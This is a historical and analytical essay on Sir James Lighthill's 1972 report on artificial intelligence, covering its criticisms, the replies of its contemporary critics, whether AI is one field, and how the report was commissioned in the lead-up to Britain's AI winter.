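# The Lighthill report on artificial intelligence (1972) and whether its criticisms still apply

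## What was the Lighthill report?

The Lighthill report, titled "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey", reviews research in artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to make computers do things that people need intelligence to do. The British applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill wrote it in 1972 for the Science Research Council (SRC), the main public funder of university science in Britain. He concluded that the field had delivered far less than its enthusiasts had promised. He attributed much of the failure to the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities open to a program tends to grow exponentially or faster as its problem gets larger.

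Many writers have blamed the report for the lean years that followed in British AI research. It also remains of interest because Lighthill's objections were fairly general and, if sound, may apply well beyond the programs he examined.

Lighthill (1924–1998) came to the subject from fluid dynamics. The University of St Andrews' *Michael James Lighthill* credits him with founding the study of how jets make noise, and with work on supersonic aircraft that proved vital to Concorde. He became director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough in 1959, and in 1969 he succeeded Paul Dirac as Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge. The SRC's chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted someone from outside AI. The Council had existed only since 1965, according to *Our history* by UKRI, which now oversees Britain's research councils, and by the early 1970s it faced a growing number of applications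 for AI projects.

The report was short and openly personal. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, set out only to describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading, correspondence and conversation. The historian Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, cites an estimate of expenses in Lighthill's papers that put the work at thirty-nine whole days. Lighthill listed about fifty people whose writings or comments he had used. He gave no summary because he thought such a report was valuable only to those who read all of it. He left costed recommendations to the SRC's boards and committees, and declined to speculate beyond the end of the twentieth century.

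Lighthill's report is dated July 1972. The SRC published it in 1973, without his specific comments on British projects, in *Artificial Intelligence: a paper symposium* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which also included commentaries by four scientists. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, defended the basic research that Lighthill had attacked, and so did Donald Michie, who had founded Britain's longest-established AI group, at Edinburgh. Roger Needham of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory broadly agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, also at Edinburgh, agreed with much of the report but wanted more weight on the psychology of thought and less on the anatomy of the brain.

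### Artificial intelligence in 1972

Most AI programs of the period were symbolic. A programmer chose symbols to represent the things and relations in some small world (for example, block A is on block B) and wrote rules for how that world could change. The program then searched for a sequence of steps from the starting state to the goal. Lighthill described many such problems as journeys across a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them, where each point is a state and each line is a permitted move between states.

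Theorem provers, the purest case, began with axioms and applied rules of logic until they reached the statement to be proved. They had raised great hopes in the 1950s and early 1960s, but Lighthill reported that by 1972 the people most involved were stressing how far the programs had fallen short of those hopes. Chess programs looked a few moves ahead and picked the line that led to the best-looking position. The best of them played roughly as well as an experienced amateur at an English county club, and chess masters beat them easily. A more practical program, DENDRAL, worked out the possible structures of a chemical compound from its mass spectrum, which records the masses of the fragments produced when an instrument breaks up the compound's molecules. DENDRAL printed the candidates in order of plausibility, and Lighthill thought it was excellent work.

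Perception was harder. Machines could recognise printed and typewritten characters, though this had proved more difficult than expected, and handwriting seemed out of reach. Programs that learned to recognise words spoken by more and more people looked feasible only for a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits.

The program that most impressed Lighthill was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd described in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It conversed in typed English about a simulated table with coloured blocks and pyramids on it. As Winograd explained in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, it combined a full grammatical analysis of each sentence with information about the context and the world under discussion. In a sample conversation in *SHRDLU the Robot*, the user said they owned the blue pyramid, and then that they owned all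 blocks that were not red but nothing that supported a pyramid. Asked whether the user owned anything in the box, the program correctly identified the blue pyramid and a blue block, although it had not been told directly about the block. Lighthill praised the thesis highly in a postscript, but noted that a large computer had been only just sufficient for a slow conversation about a very small world.

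Robots with cameras and arms also existed. A version of Edinburgh's robot, Freddy, came into service as a complete hand-eye system in May 1971, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Robot memories*. Its best-known feat came in 1973, after Lighthill had finished writing. Using a single camera, Freddy found the pieces of a toy car and a toy boat in a heap of wooden parts and put both together in about sixteen hours. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* attributes the slowness to the limited computing power available to control the robot's movements.

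That power was tiny by present standards. Freddy's main computer had a memory of 64k words of 24 bits each, or about 192 kilobytes; a phone with eight gigabytes has about forty thousand times as much. The machine that AI researchers most wanted was the American PDP-10. The Computer History Wiki's *KI10* lists a new processor for it, first shipped in May 1972, that took about a millionth of a second per instruction, and puts the price of a whole system at between half a million and a million dollars. The previous model, from 1967, was about three times slower, according to the Computer History Wiki's *KA10*. So a well-equipped laboratory could count on perhaps a million instructions a second, usually shared among its researchers. One chip of the kind that now trains neural networks performs roughly a quadrillion arithmetic operations a second, about a billion times as many, though an instruction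 and an arithmetic operation are not quite the same unit.

Few groups did this work. Sutherland credited almost all the recent progress to the United States, and most of that to MIT, Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute. According to Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, the main British centres were Edinburgh and Sussex. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. Sutherland thought much British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, but Michie rejected this.

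John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI and a severe critic of the report, agreed with Lighthill that the results were modest. In his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he called the field "only moderately successful" and guessed that it was making solid progress faster than most social sciences and more slowly than many physical sciences. But he disputed Lighthill's explanation, and with it the view that the central research was not worth doing.

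### The vocabulary of search

The argument between Lighthill and his critics depends on a few technical terms, which an example can illustrate. Suppose a program has to plan a train trip from Cambridge to Edinburgh.

The program can begin by listing every station that a traveller could go to first, then every station within reach of each of those, and so on. These lists form a search tree, the branching set of action sequences that a program could examine. Each path from the root is a possible itinerary. The branching factor is the average number of options at each step. If every station offers four onward connections, the branching factor is four, and the tree holds four itineraries with one leg and sixteen with two, most of which go nowhere near Edinburgh.

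A heuristic is a fallible rule that reduces the amount of searching. For this journey, Needham suggested the rule of going to London first. A program that follows it can ignore every branch that starts in another direction. The rule usually gives a sensible result, but Needham warned that it is not always reliable. A traveller who changes at Peterborough, for example, can avoid the detour through London.

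An evaluation function is a formula that scores how good a position or state is. For the journey, it might be the straight-line distance left to travel, where a lower score is better. In chess, it might add up the values of the pieces on each side and adjust the total for features such as the king's safety. Evaluation functions can also mislead. London is about fifty miles south of Cambridge, so a program that used only distance would rank Needham's route among the worst. The formula doesn't account for where the fast trains run, as his rule does.

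When Lighthill called a program heuristic, he meant that it stored and used a large amount of knowledge drawn from human experience of the problem. McCarthy objected that a heuristic is ordinarily any device for reducing the combinatorial explosion. The London rule fits both definitions, since it shortens the search and comes from someone who knew the railways. But much of later AI has involved rules that programs worked out themselves, which would count as heuristics for McCarthy but not for Lighthill.

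A knowledge base is the store of facts a program uses, in this case the list of stations and the timetable. The universe of discourse is the limited set of things the program can deal with. Here it contains stations, trains and times, so a question about whether to take an umbrella falls outside it. The universe of discourse of Winograd's program SHRDLU was a table-top with a box and some blocks and pyramids. A small universe made programming much easier. SHRDLU could resolve an ambiguous sentence by proving theorems about the blocks because there were so few facts to reason about.

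### How present systems differ

Present-day AI systems learn from examples instead of having programmers write out their knowledge rule by rule. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, and the largest networks have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training usually starts with random parameters. A training program feeds in an example, measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, shifts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A large language model trains on text. It receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and training raises the probability of the fragment that actually came next in the passage. Further training makes the model follow instructions and carry out tasks. Reasoning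 models are also trained, often on problems whose answers a computer can check, to work through intermediate steps before answering. Much of what such a system has learned is spread across its parameters, so it need not have a separate knowledge base that someone could read. Its universe of discourse covers more or less anything people have written about, and no programmer sets its limits.

Lighthill treated neural networks mainly as models of the nervous system, useful for testing ideas about a region such as the cerebellar cortex. He did not expect them to become the basis of practical machines. He also remarked that researchers did not then consider learning programs applicable to chess at all.

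### The main criticisms

Lighthill made five criticisms that one can still put to the test:

1. As a program's knowledge base grows, the number of combinations that it may have to consider grows so fast that extra computer power soon brings little benefit.
2. Successful programs owe their success to what people already know about the problem, so that the intelligence is human and the computer adds only "speed, reliability and biddability".
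3. A general-purpose program, able to solve problems across a wide field as people can, was in 1972 as remote as ever.
4. AI researchers had made promises that they could not keep, and some of them were still making wild predictions.
5. AI is not one coherent field, because the research that was supposed to link practical automation with the study of the brain had failed to connect them.

The criticisms of search, of borrowed intelligence and of generality form a single argument. If blind search quickly grows too large to be practical, a program needs knowledge to guide it. If people have to supply that knowledge one subject at a time, each program will work only in the subject for which someone has prepared it, and a general machine will remain out of reach. The weak step is the claim that people have to supply the knowledge. Lighthill had good evidence that the successful programs of his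 day got their knowledge from human experts, but this does not show that a machine could never acquire it in another way. Sutherland noticed this weakness in August 1972, a month after the date on the report. He conceded that nobody yet knew how to make a program create its own heuristics, but added that nobody could prove it impossible.

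## Is artificial intelligence one field of research?

Lighthill's claim that AI is not one coherent field is somewhat separate from his criticisms of search, borrowed intelligence and generality. It mattered to the Science Research Council because the Council awarded grants through boards and committees, each with its own subject, and needed to know whether the applications labelled AI belonged together. Lighthill sorted the research into three categories according to its long-term aims.

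### The three categories

Category A, or Advanced Automation, covers machines that replace people for a specific purpose. Lighthill's examples include programs to read handwriting, recognise speech, translate between languages, pack parcels into containers, prove theorems and infer the structure of chemical compounds, as DENDRAL did. He thought this work should be judged like any other automation, by comparing it with conventional engineering, which was hard to beat. For example, the British firm Smith's Aviation had used classical control technology to build an automatic landing system for large aircraft. It landed them better than human pilots did, and the Air Registration Board had certified it after demanding evidence of a failure rate below one in ten million.

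Category C is computer-based research on the central nervous system. A researcher builds a model of some process in the brain or mind and compares its behaviour with experimental data. Some models dealt with a particular brain region, such as the visual cortex. Others dealt with memory, how people interpret sentences, or the order in which children acquire abstract concepts. Lighthill thought that psychology had gained the most so far, partly because programming a theory could show that it could not work.

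The letter B stands for both "Bridge" and "Building Robots". Lighthill used "robot" much more widely than most people do, to mean any automatic device, with or without a body, that mimics a range of human functions without replacing people at anything useful. A chess program was a robot in this sense, and so was SHRDLU, Winograd's program for conversing about blocks on a table. A factory machine that welded cars was not, because it did a useful job. Lighthill also speculated that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth. In support, he noted that the robots operated in a child's world of games, puzzles and toy bricks. Sutherland answered that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

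Even well-informed readers had trouble applying the scheme. Michie pointed out that it put computer chess in B but robot parcel-packing in A. McCarthy thought Lighthill had put chess in A. Sutherland could not tell who was meant to be working in B. He observed that some of the most distinguished people in AI, including Winograd and Marvin Minsky of MIT, would place themselves in B, and he suspected that Lighthill was crediting some of their achievements to C.

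### Lighthill's argument

The argument against AI as a single field has four steps:

1. Categories A and C both have clear aims, but the aims are different.
2. Only category B could unite them.
3. Category B has achieved little and has not given good reasons for its own existence.
4. Therefore AI is not a coherent field, and it will split.

Lighthill argued that A and C had different aims, even though researchers in both talked about pattern recognition, language and learning. He thought the shared words exaggerated the overlap. An engineer who wants a machine to read addresses on envelopes does not need to know how the eye and brain do it. A was more closely related to control engineering and general computer science than to C, which was closer to neurobiology and psychology. If AI had consisted only of A and C, Lighthill would have given them entirely separate funding and university departments.

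The case for treating artificial intelligence as one field therefore depended on B. Lighthill held that B's main justification was what it could supply to the other two, such as general knowledge about automatic devices for A and working models of human functions for C. He reported that it was going badly. Robots needed a great deal of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes, even against a plain background. Hand-eye coordination required formidable engineering, although the goal was only something like what an octopus can learn. General problem-solving programs had always disappointed on actual problems. Many theorists had begun to say that research on robot reasoning did not need a physical robot, which Lighthill took as a further sign that the bridge between A and C was breaking down.

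He therefore expected that, over the next 25 years, successful areas within A and C would form stronger ties with the fields that used their results than with B. Automation researchers would work more closely with control engineers, and those who modelled the mind would work more closely with psychologists and neurobiologists. Category B would lose prestige and later funding, and A or C would absorb its better projects. He saw an early sign of this in Japan, where the government had announced a £40 million programme specifically for factory assembly. There was a precedent in computer-aided design, which general research had dominated at first, before particular industries developed specialised versions for their own problems.

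The argument has two weaknesses. The first is the assumption that only B could unite the field. A shared theory or set of methods can also unite subjects with different aims, as Michie soon pointed out. The second is that if B is defined as research that has no practical use and does not explain the brain, any project that becomes useful or explains the brain can be moved to A or C, and B will always look unproductive.

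### SHRDLU as a possible bridge

Lighthill's treatment of SHRDLU illustrates the problem with the definition. He added his postscript about the program because it had revived the hope that AI was a single subject in people who would otherwise have agreed with him. Winograd's thesis on the program was then less than two years old.

The hope was understandable, since SHRDLU seemed to contribute to all three categories. It was a robot in Lighthill's sense, and a more successful one than any hand-eye machine. It also gave psychologists a new way to think about language, in which a person's knowledge of the subject guides even the fine details of interpretation. And if a program could use knowledge to interpret sentences, machine translation might become possible. This was the category A goal that had produced what Lighthill called the most notorious disappointments, with enormous spending and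 very little useful result.

Lighthill accepted the contribution to psychology but rejected the rest. SHRDLU relied on knowledge of the table-top to analyse each sentence. He argued that in a larger world this knowledge would be harder to organise and the interactions would multiply, so the combinatorial explosion would severely hinder any attempt to extend the same methods. He remarked that one swallow does not make a summer, counted the thesis mainly as a success for category C, and did not change his opinion of category B.

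Sutherland thought the remark particularly out of place because Winograd's program, which Lighthill credited to category C, had very neatly brought together ten years of earlier work in category B. Winograd wrote it in languages that other AI researchers had developed, including PLANNER, which was mainly Carl Hewitt's work, and the program's grammar resembled one by William Woods.

Lighthill was right, however, that the methods would not extend far. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991), described a demonstration at MIT that had made Winograd's imaginary blocks seem more realistic than they were. A program used a camera and a robot arm to copy a structure of white wooden blocks set against a black background. Since one program could see and move real blocks, it seemed safe for another to assume a perfect description of them. But the copying program depended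 on rectangular blocks and careful lighting, and would have failed with simple curved objects. The large language models that now converse about almost anything did not come from adding facts and procedures to SHRDLU.

### Did category B have aims of its own?

Several critics rejected the idea that B existed to serve A and C. Sutherland proposed that the letter should stand for "basic" research, which aimed to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, describe them formally and discover the principles behind them. He thought neither A nor C could do this. Someone working in A has to find the cheapest solution, which may involve no intelligence. A fairly simple system that follows a radio beam can land an aircraft, for instance. Someone working in C has to reproduce the peculiarities of real brains, including their mistakes. People can hold only about seven items in short-term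 memory, and a psychologist's model has to respect that limit even if it has little to do with intelligence in general.

McCarthy similarly objected that Lighthill's categories left out AI's main scientific activity, the study of the structure of information and of problem solving, independently of applications and of how animals or people solve problems. He argued that the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". He also used the landing system to distinguish AI from control engineering. Conventional methods worked because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position and somebody guaranteed that the runway was straight and clear. A machine that had to find a dirt strip by sight, tell it from a road and avoid cows would need AI.

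McCarthy's principle is plausible, but it does not guarantee a unified science. A chess master and a chess program both look ahead, but the master considers very few positions and the program considers an enormous number. The problem limits the possible solutions but does not determine which one a given solver will use. A general theory of what all solvers have in common may exist, but someone has to find it, and it might explain little.

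Michie called the missing theory "intelligence theory" and offered Lighthill a comparison from Lighthill's own profession. Aircraft designers and students of bird flight have different aims, but aerodynamics connects their work. Wind tunnels are equipment for testing aerodynamic ideas, and Michie argued that robots played the same role in AI. He considered calling "building robots" the bridge between automation and brain research as misleading as calling "building wind tunnels" the bridge between aircraft and birds.

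This deals well with Lighthill's picture of robots as ends in themselves, and it shows that something other than B could unite A and C. But aerodynamics had equations that applied to any wing, and engineers could use measurements on a small model to predict how a full-sized aircraft would behave. AI had nothing of the kind in 1972. Michie could list some useful results, including theorems about guided search and methods for pruning search trees, but he admitted that the equivalent science, which would make AI one field, was still at a primitive stage. McCarthy came close to conceding this too when he wrote that no comprehensive review of AI existed, most likely because there was confusion in the field about what its main approaches, achievements and issues were.

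Longuet-Higgins took a position between the two sides. He thought Lighthill's most valuable contribution was to ask whether each project's purpose was technological or scientific. An SRC panel had recently grouped several topics under "machine intelligence" because none of them seemed to require the study of human thought. Longuet-Higgins remarked that analytical chemistry would also qualify by that standard. He thought the scientific value of AI lay in precise, testable theories of thought and perception. He gave the sciences that AI would enrich the name "cognitive science", a term that many people trace to this comment. They included parts of mathematics, linguistics, psychology and physiology, and he preferred the singular because he believed that in the end nobody could study them in isolation. He was also proposing a unified field, but one with different members, which had room for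 SHRDLU as a model of human understanding and much less room for a robot that packed parcels.

### What category B gave to the others

Lighthill had also claimed that B supplied little to neighbouring areas. Sutherland disagreed, saying that almost all the important new ideas had come from B, and he named several programming techniques. One was list processing, which lets a program build and rearrange data structures without reserving storage for them in advance. Another was backtracking, in which a program that reaches a dead end undoes its recent steps and tries an alternative.

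Needham disputed how new these techniques were. He wrote that backtracking was very old, and that the idea of storing knowledge as procedures was only a year or two younger than programming itself. According to Sutherland, researchers had recently realised that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it considers the meaning. Needham had met that idea sixteen years earlier, in work on machine translation, and it was not new even then. He agreed that AI researchers had done excellent work in packaging such techniques into attractive programming languages, but he did not think such side effects could justify the research. McCarthy, who defended AI, agreed in part. He described its contributions to practical computing as significant but "mostly peripheral" to its central ideas. The programming language LISP, which he had designed for AI, was useful in physics, but its useful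 features had nothing specifically to do with intelligence.

Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed from 1966 to 1972, is a better test because it was plainly in category B and its later influence is known. It had a television camera and a rangefinder on a wheeled electronics rack, and it moved among large painted blocks in half a dozen specially prepared rooms. The funding proposal mentioned reconnaissance, but Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) explain in *Shakey* that the researchers really wanted a test bed for combining all the branches of AI.

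To plan Shakey's routes, Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael invented a search method called A* (pronounced "A star"). It gives each point *n* on the map a score:

*f(n) = g(n) + h(n)*

Here *g(n)* is the distance travelled to reach *n*, and *h(n)* is an estimate of the distance still to go. The program always continues from the point with the lowest total. On the train journey from Cambridge to Edinburgh, Peterborough is roughly 45 miles from Cambridge by rail and 260 miles from Edinburgh in a straight line, so its total is about 305. London's total is about 60 plus 330, or 390, so the program explores the Peterborough route first. As long as the estimate is never greater than the true remaining distance, A* is certain to find the shortest route. The straight-line distance always meets this condition.

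The leading journals of the day rejected the paper on A*. Hart suspects they sent it to mathematicians, who found proofs about graphs with a finite number of points uninteresting. It finally appeared in 1968. Kuipers and colleagues report that most of the methods map services use to find routes are now variants of A*. The Mars rover Curiosity uses a descendant of it to get around obstacles.

Shakey led to other useful inventions. Its planning program, STRIPS, described each action by what must be true beforehand, what the action makes true and what it makes false. For example, to move block A from block C to block B, nothing may be on top of A or B. Afterwards, A is on B and C is clear. Most modern planning programs use rules of this type or ones derived from them, and one such system has scheduled production at an Australian brewery. The Shakey team also devised the modern form of the Hough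 transform, a method for finding lines in images. Some cars use it to detect lane markings and warn drivers who drift out of their lane.

This is strong evidence against the claim that B had nothing to offer A. It also supports one of Sutherland's arguments for building physical robots, which was that a machine with a camera would expose problems people overlook when they prepare a program's input by hand. The Shakey team had intended to use existing vision software, but found very little and had to invent their own. Needham himself had cited the theorem about A* as a general principle that AI had discovered, though he doubted there were many more to find.

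However, two of A*'s inventors, Hart and Nilsson, helped to write this account of its success, and somebody might have found the method without a robot. Lighthill's opinion of the robots themselves also holds up reasonably well. Hart acknowledges that Shakey never reached the level its makers had first hoped. Brooks noted that it worked only because of its carefully lit rooms and painted blocks, and that twenty years later no mobile robot had matched all aspects of its performance in a more general environment. But Lighthill's report gave too little weight to the possibility that a disappointing robot could come from a very productive research project, as Shakey did.

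B contributed less to C than to A. Sutherland said that AI had given psychologists new concepts, such as networks that represent the meanings of words, and had raised their standards of precision. McCarthy believed that AI had helped psychologists move beyond behaviourism, which limited theories to what an observer could see from outside. However, he thought its contributions to neurophysiology had been small and mostly negative, because they showed that certain proposed mechanisms could not work as claimed. Lighthill greatly underestimated B's contribution to A, but his doubts about its contribution to C were more reasonable.

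### The split

Lighthill's forecast covered the period to about 1997. By then a good deal of what he predicted had happened.

In 1991 Brooks wrote that computer vision, robotics and AI had "fairly separate conferences and specialty journals". He described an unspoken agreement that vision researchers would turn images into complete three-dimensional descriptions of objects, AI researchers would reason about those descriptions, and roboticists would work out how to move an arm or a set of wheels accordingly. Few people connected the parts to see whether they worked together. Rajan and Saffiotti (2017), in *Towards a science of integrated AI and Robotics*, likewise describe AI and robotics as fields that began together and later separated. AI researchers concentrated on problems abstracted from the real world, while roboticists tended to come from mechanical and electrical engineering.

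The division continued after Lighthill's 25 years were up. Sloman (2006), in *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, said that AI had been fragmenting since the 1970s into communities with their own problems, methods, conferences and journals. Brachman (2006), in *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, discussed the common view that a field united 25 years earlier had become a loose set of specialties whose researchers had little interest in each other's work. That would put the united field around 1981, although Lighthill had denied in 1972 that any such unity existed. Brachman feared that the split would leave nobody to study how components that are not intelligent on their own can produce intelligence together. Winograd seemed less troubled. In 2007 the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's quoted him as expecting a world with many "somewhat intelligent" systems that would not converge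 on anything like human intelligence.

Much of category C also acquired a separate identity. Bibel's *On a Scientific Discipline (Once) Named AI* (2018) describes cognitive science as a breakaway from AI, founded by researchers frustrated by the emphasis on quick applications. Bibel links this to the AI boom of the 1980s, although the journal *Cognitive Science* had already started in 1977. He argues that the separation had no scientific basis, because both fields study the same phenomena by the same methods. In his view, historical accident has scattered the original subject of AI among at least half a dozen disciplines, with a great deal of duplicated effort.

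The field did split, and roboticists and cognitive scientists moved in roughly the directions Lighthill had expected. But he was less accurate about where most of the divisions would form and why. Vision, language and planning became separate specialties within computer science, mostly without being absorbed into the industries or sciences that used their results. Sloman's main explanation is ordinary growth. As more people joined the field and found deeper problems, they could barely keep up with their own area, let alone anyone else's. Much the same happens in successful sciences, and physics is still considered one subject despite its many specialised journals. Sloman also gives a cause that Lighthill would have recognised. When extravagant predictions failed, researchers repeatedly blamed their tools and rushed to new ones, which divided them into factions that knew little of each other's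 work.

### The convergence

From about 2010 the specialties began to come back together, because neural networks trained on large amounts of data started to outperform the separate methods each had developed. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy (2021) described this change in *The ongoing consolidation in AI is incredible*. When he entered the field about ten years earlier, vision, speech, language and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) were completely separate. Researchers in one could not read the papers of another, and some of the approaches did not involve machine learning at all. By 2021 all four used nearly the same neural network.

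That network was the Transformer, which Google researchers had designed in 2017 for machine translation. It takes a sequence of items and learns which of them are relevant to interpreting or predicting the others. Almost any data can be put into this form. A sentence is a sequence of words, an image can be cut into a sequence of small patches, and a robot's experience can be recorded as a sequence of situations, actions and rewards. Karpathy noted that about 200 lines of code are enough to define the network, and that researchers can often copy an improvement from one area to another.

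This undermines the second step of Lighthill's argument. A common method has done much to unite the parts of AI, so they did not need a special bridging activity. McCarthy had expected something similar. He wrote in his review that researchers would continue to invent general schemes for intelligent behaviour, and that one of them would most likely prove adequate eventually. But he had in mind schemes for writing down knowledge that people would supply, whereas a Transformer acquires most of its knowledge in training.

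The history of neural networks also fits poorly with Lighthill's categories. He placed them almost entirely in C, brain research, but they have since become the main tool of A, automation. Ideas did therefore move from one to the other, although they became much less biological. An artificial neuron is a very crude imitation of a real one, and engineers usually judge a new network by its performance, with little concern for whether a brain could work that way.

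However, using the same method does not give people the same aim. Doctors and economists both use statistics, but medicine and economics are still separate fields. Someone who wants to know how the visual cortex works and someone who wants a machine to sort parcels have different goals and standards of success, even if they train similar networks. Lighthill's separation of A from C remains sound in this respect. The answer to the SRC's practical question has changed, though, because it makes much more sense to train researchers together, buy them the same equipment and have the same experts assess their proposals when they all use one set of techniques.

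### Does the name refer to anything?

Needham thought that AI should not have a name. He called it "a rather pernicious label to attach to a very mixed bunch of activities", and argued that the term was too indefinite for a funding council to have a coherent policy about it. A council that decided AI was bad would penalise sound efforts to make computers do difficult new tasks, while one that decided it was good would waste a lot of money. Doubts about the name were as old as the field. In 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, preferred "complex information processing", according to *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* (Shalizi, 2025).

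Meyer (2018), in *A Popperian Falsification of Artificial Intelligence*, defends Lighthill by taking this idea further. Meyer argues that AI is ordinary computer science described in the language of human intelligence, and that AI programs are "just normal computer programs" in which programmers express their ideas. The title refers to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try hard to refute their own theories. Meyer claims that Lighthill refuted AI in 1972 and that the refutation still applies.

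The view that AI programs are normal programs, in which programmers express their ideas in code, has some merit for the programs of Lighthill's time. One could trace what DENDRAL did to rules that chemists and programmers had put into it. The view fits trained networks badly, even by Meyer's own classification. He assigns deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, partly to category A and partly to B. He includes B because deep learning works without anyone having to program ideas into the algorithm. If so, it cannot also be a case of programmers expressing their ideas in code. A trained network is still a normal program in that programmers write the training procedure and the network runs on an ordinary computer, but that is not enough to show that AI has no subject matter of its own.

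Meyer also attributes to AI the belief that all knowledge consists of sentences provable from axioms. Some early researchers did hope to represent knowledge that way, but that description doesn't fit a neural network whose knowledge is spread over billions of numbers. Meyer also wrongly predicted that more and more of the best chess players would learn to defeat computers. Lighthill was more moderate than this defence of him. He never said that anyone had refuted AI, and he expected substantial progress in both A and C.

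The linguist Emily Bender (2026) makes a more serious modern version of Needham's complaint in *Artificial Intelligence*. She argues that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and never has, and that it began as marketing. McCarthy and three colleagues used it in their proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College because they needed one label for topics as different as programming languages and artificial neurons. People now apply it to systems that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text. Bender believes that the common name creates the illusion of one flexible thing that can do all this, when the systems are separate and even those with similar components are "all purpose-built".

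Bender accepts that AI is the name of a research field, with conferences that go back to 1969, but she objects to treating its products as one technology. She also separates different meanings of "general". A learning method may be general because people can apply it to many kinds of data, even though each system they train with it does only one job. A single system that could learn as flexibly as a person would be general in a much stronger sense.

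Karpathy's observations from 2021 show only that the method is general. Vision and speech researchers were using the same design, but they still trained separate networks for separate tasks, as Bender says. The case against her has become stronger since then because single models have taken over many of the tasks. One large model, with one set of parameters, can now translate a letter, describe a photograph and write a computer program. Laboratories have also trained related models to produce commands for robots. Bender lists translation and text generation as different technologies, but many users now use the same system for both.

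One could reply on Bender's behalf that developers still add each ability deliberately, by choosing training data for it. They often do, but calling the resulting system "purpose-built" stretches the term. Most people would call a system general-purpose if it was built for hundreds of purposes at once and also handles requests its developers never thought of. It doesn't have to be as flexible as a person to show that these abilities now belong to one technology.

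Bender is largely right about the rest of her list. A program that matches faces and one that recommends films may have very little in common with a language model beyond the way they were trained, and evidence that one of them works is almost no evidence that the others do. Needham's warning about policy therefore still applies to the word "AI", though less so to the large general models. A funding council or legislature that means those models can now refer to them as a definite category, instead of using "AI", which also includes chess engines.

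## How was the report made, and did it cause the AI winter in Britain?

The SRC had to decide how much of the work labelled AI to fund. In the decade after Lighthill's report, money and jobs for British AI researchers were scarce. Many of them remember the period as an AI winter, a term from the 1980s for a time of reduced funding and interest in the field, and they usually blame the report. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, writes that the report provoked "a massive loss of confidence in AI by the academic establishment". Jim Howe ran Edinburgh's AI department from 1977 to 1996, so he saw the consequences at first hand. But some of the trouble he describes began before Lighthill wrote the report.

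### The commission

Brian Flowers, the SRC's chairman, wrote to Lighthill on 20 September 1971. Agar, who worked from Lighthill's papers at University College London, concludes that the SRC gave a preliminary steer to a report that appeared independent. The direction of the report may therefore not have been entirely Lighthill's own choice. However, some guidance is normal when a client commissions a review, and it doesn't prove that Flowers wanted a hostile verdict.

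The SRC had reason to worry about Edinburgh. Michie had started an AI group there in 1963, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins and the psychologist Richard Gregory later joined him from Cambridge. In 1966 a large SRC grant to all three paid for a new Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024, *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*). The three men soon fell out over what AI research was for. Michie wanted to discover principles for designing intelligent robots, while the other two wanted to use computers to understand the human mind. Gregory left for Bristol in 1970, and the university turned the department into a School of Artificial Intelligence under a steering committee, but the quarrels went on. Howe says the SRC learned of the discord and responded by inviting Lighthill to review the field.

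The sides in this dispute correspond roughly to Lighthill's categories A (automation) and C (research on the brain and mind). Michie may have supplied these categories. In a survey of British computing research delivered to the SRC in the mid-1960s, he drew the field as a dumbbell. One end, marked A, stood for advanced computer science and automation, and the other, marked C, for computer-based research on the central nervous system. He called the bar between them a bridge and put a question mark on it. Agar thinks Lighthill must have based his own map on this drawing, directly or indirectly, and the shared letters make that hard to doubt. But Lighthill changed what the bridge meant. For Michie it was a channel of communication between the two kinds of research, and he put machine intelligence at the A end. Lighthill made it a third kind of research and put most of what he disliked there.

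Lighthill drew up a list of people to approach. The names Agar quotes from it are all of people at British institutions, including Needham, the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner and a speech researcher at the Post Office. Lighthill visited Edinburgh in 1972, and in February he wrote to Michie and to Alan Cook, an Edinburgh physicist about to move to Cambridge. Agar suggests that Cook, who was leaving, could have given Lighthill a particularly frank briefing. Lighthill submitted his report to Flowers on 23 March, six months after the first letter. He charged £12.60 a day for thirty-nine days, or £491.40 in total.

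Flowers then planned a small group that he would chair. Its members were to be Lighthill, Needham, Sutherland, two other specialists in the brain and mind, and a computer scientist from Essex. Nobody from Edinburgh was included. But a contact whom Agar identifies only as "J" leaked Michie the first thirty-five pages of a draft of Flowers's submission to the SRC, and by August 1972 Michie had written an unpublished reply.

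The published version omitted Lighthill's comments on British projects, which spared the groups concerned some embarrassment but made the criticism harder to answer. Michie asked in his published comment whether Lighthill's low opinion of robot building applied to British robotics at all. If it did, he thought Lighthill should have said so plainly.

Flowers also had advice from a panel of the SRC's Computing Science Committee, which had examined the more machine-oriented part of AI and recommended special encouragement for it. The committee's review, published in June 1972, listed machine intelligence as one of three areas of long-range research for increased support. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, maintains that this was the SRC's official policy, endorsed by its Council. He says that the chairman commissioned Lighthill's report privately, and that it displaced the official plan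 even though it never went to the Council.

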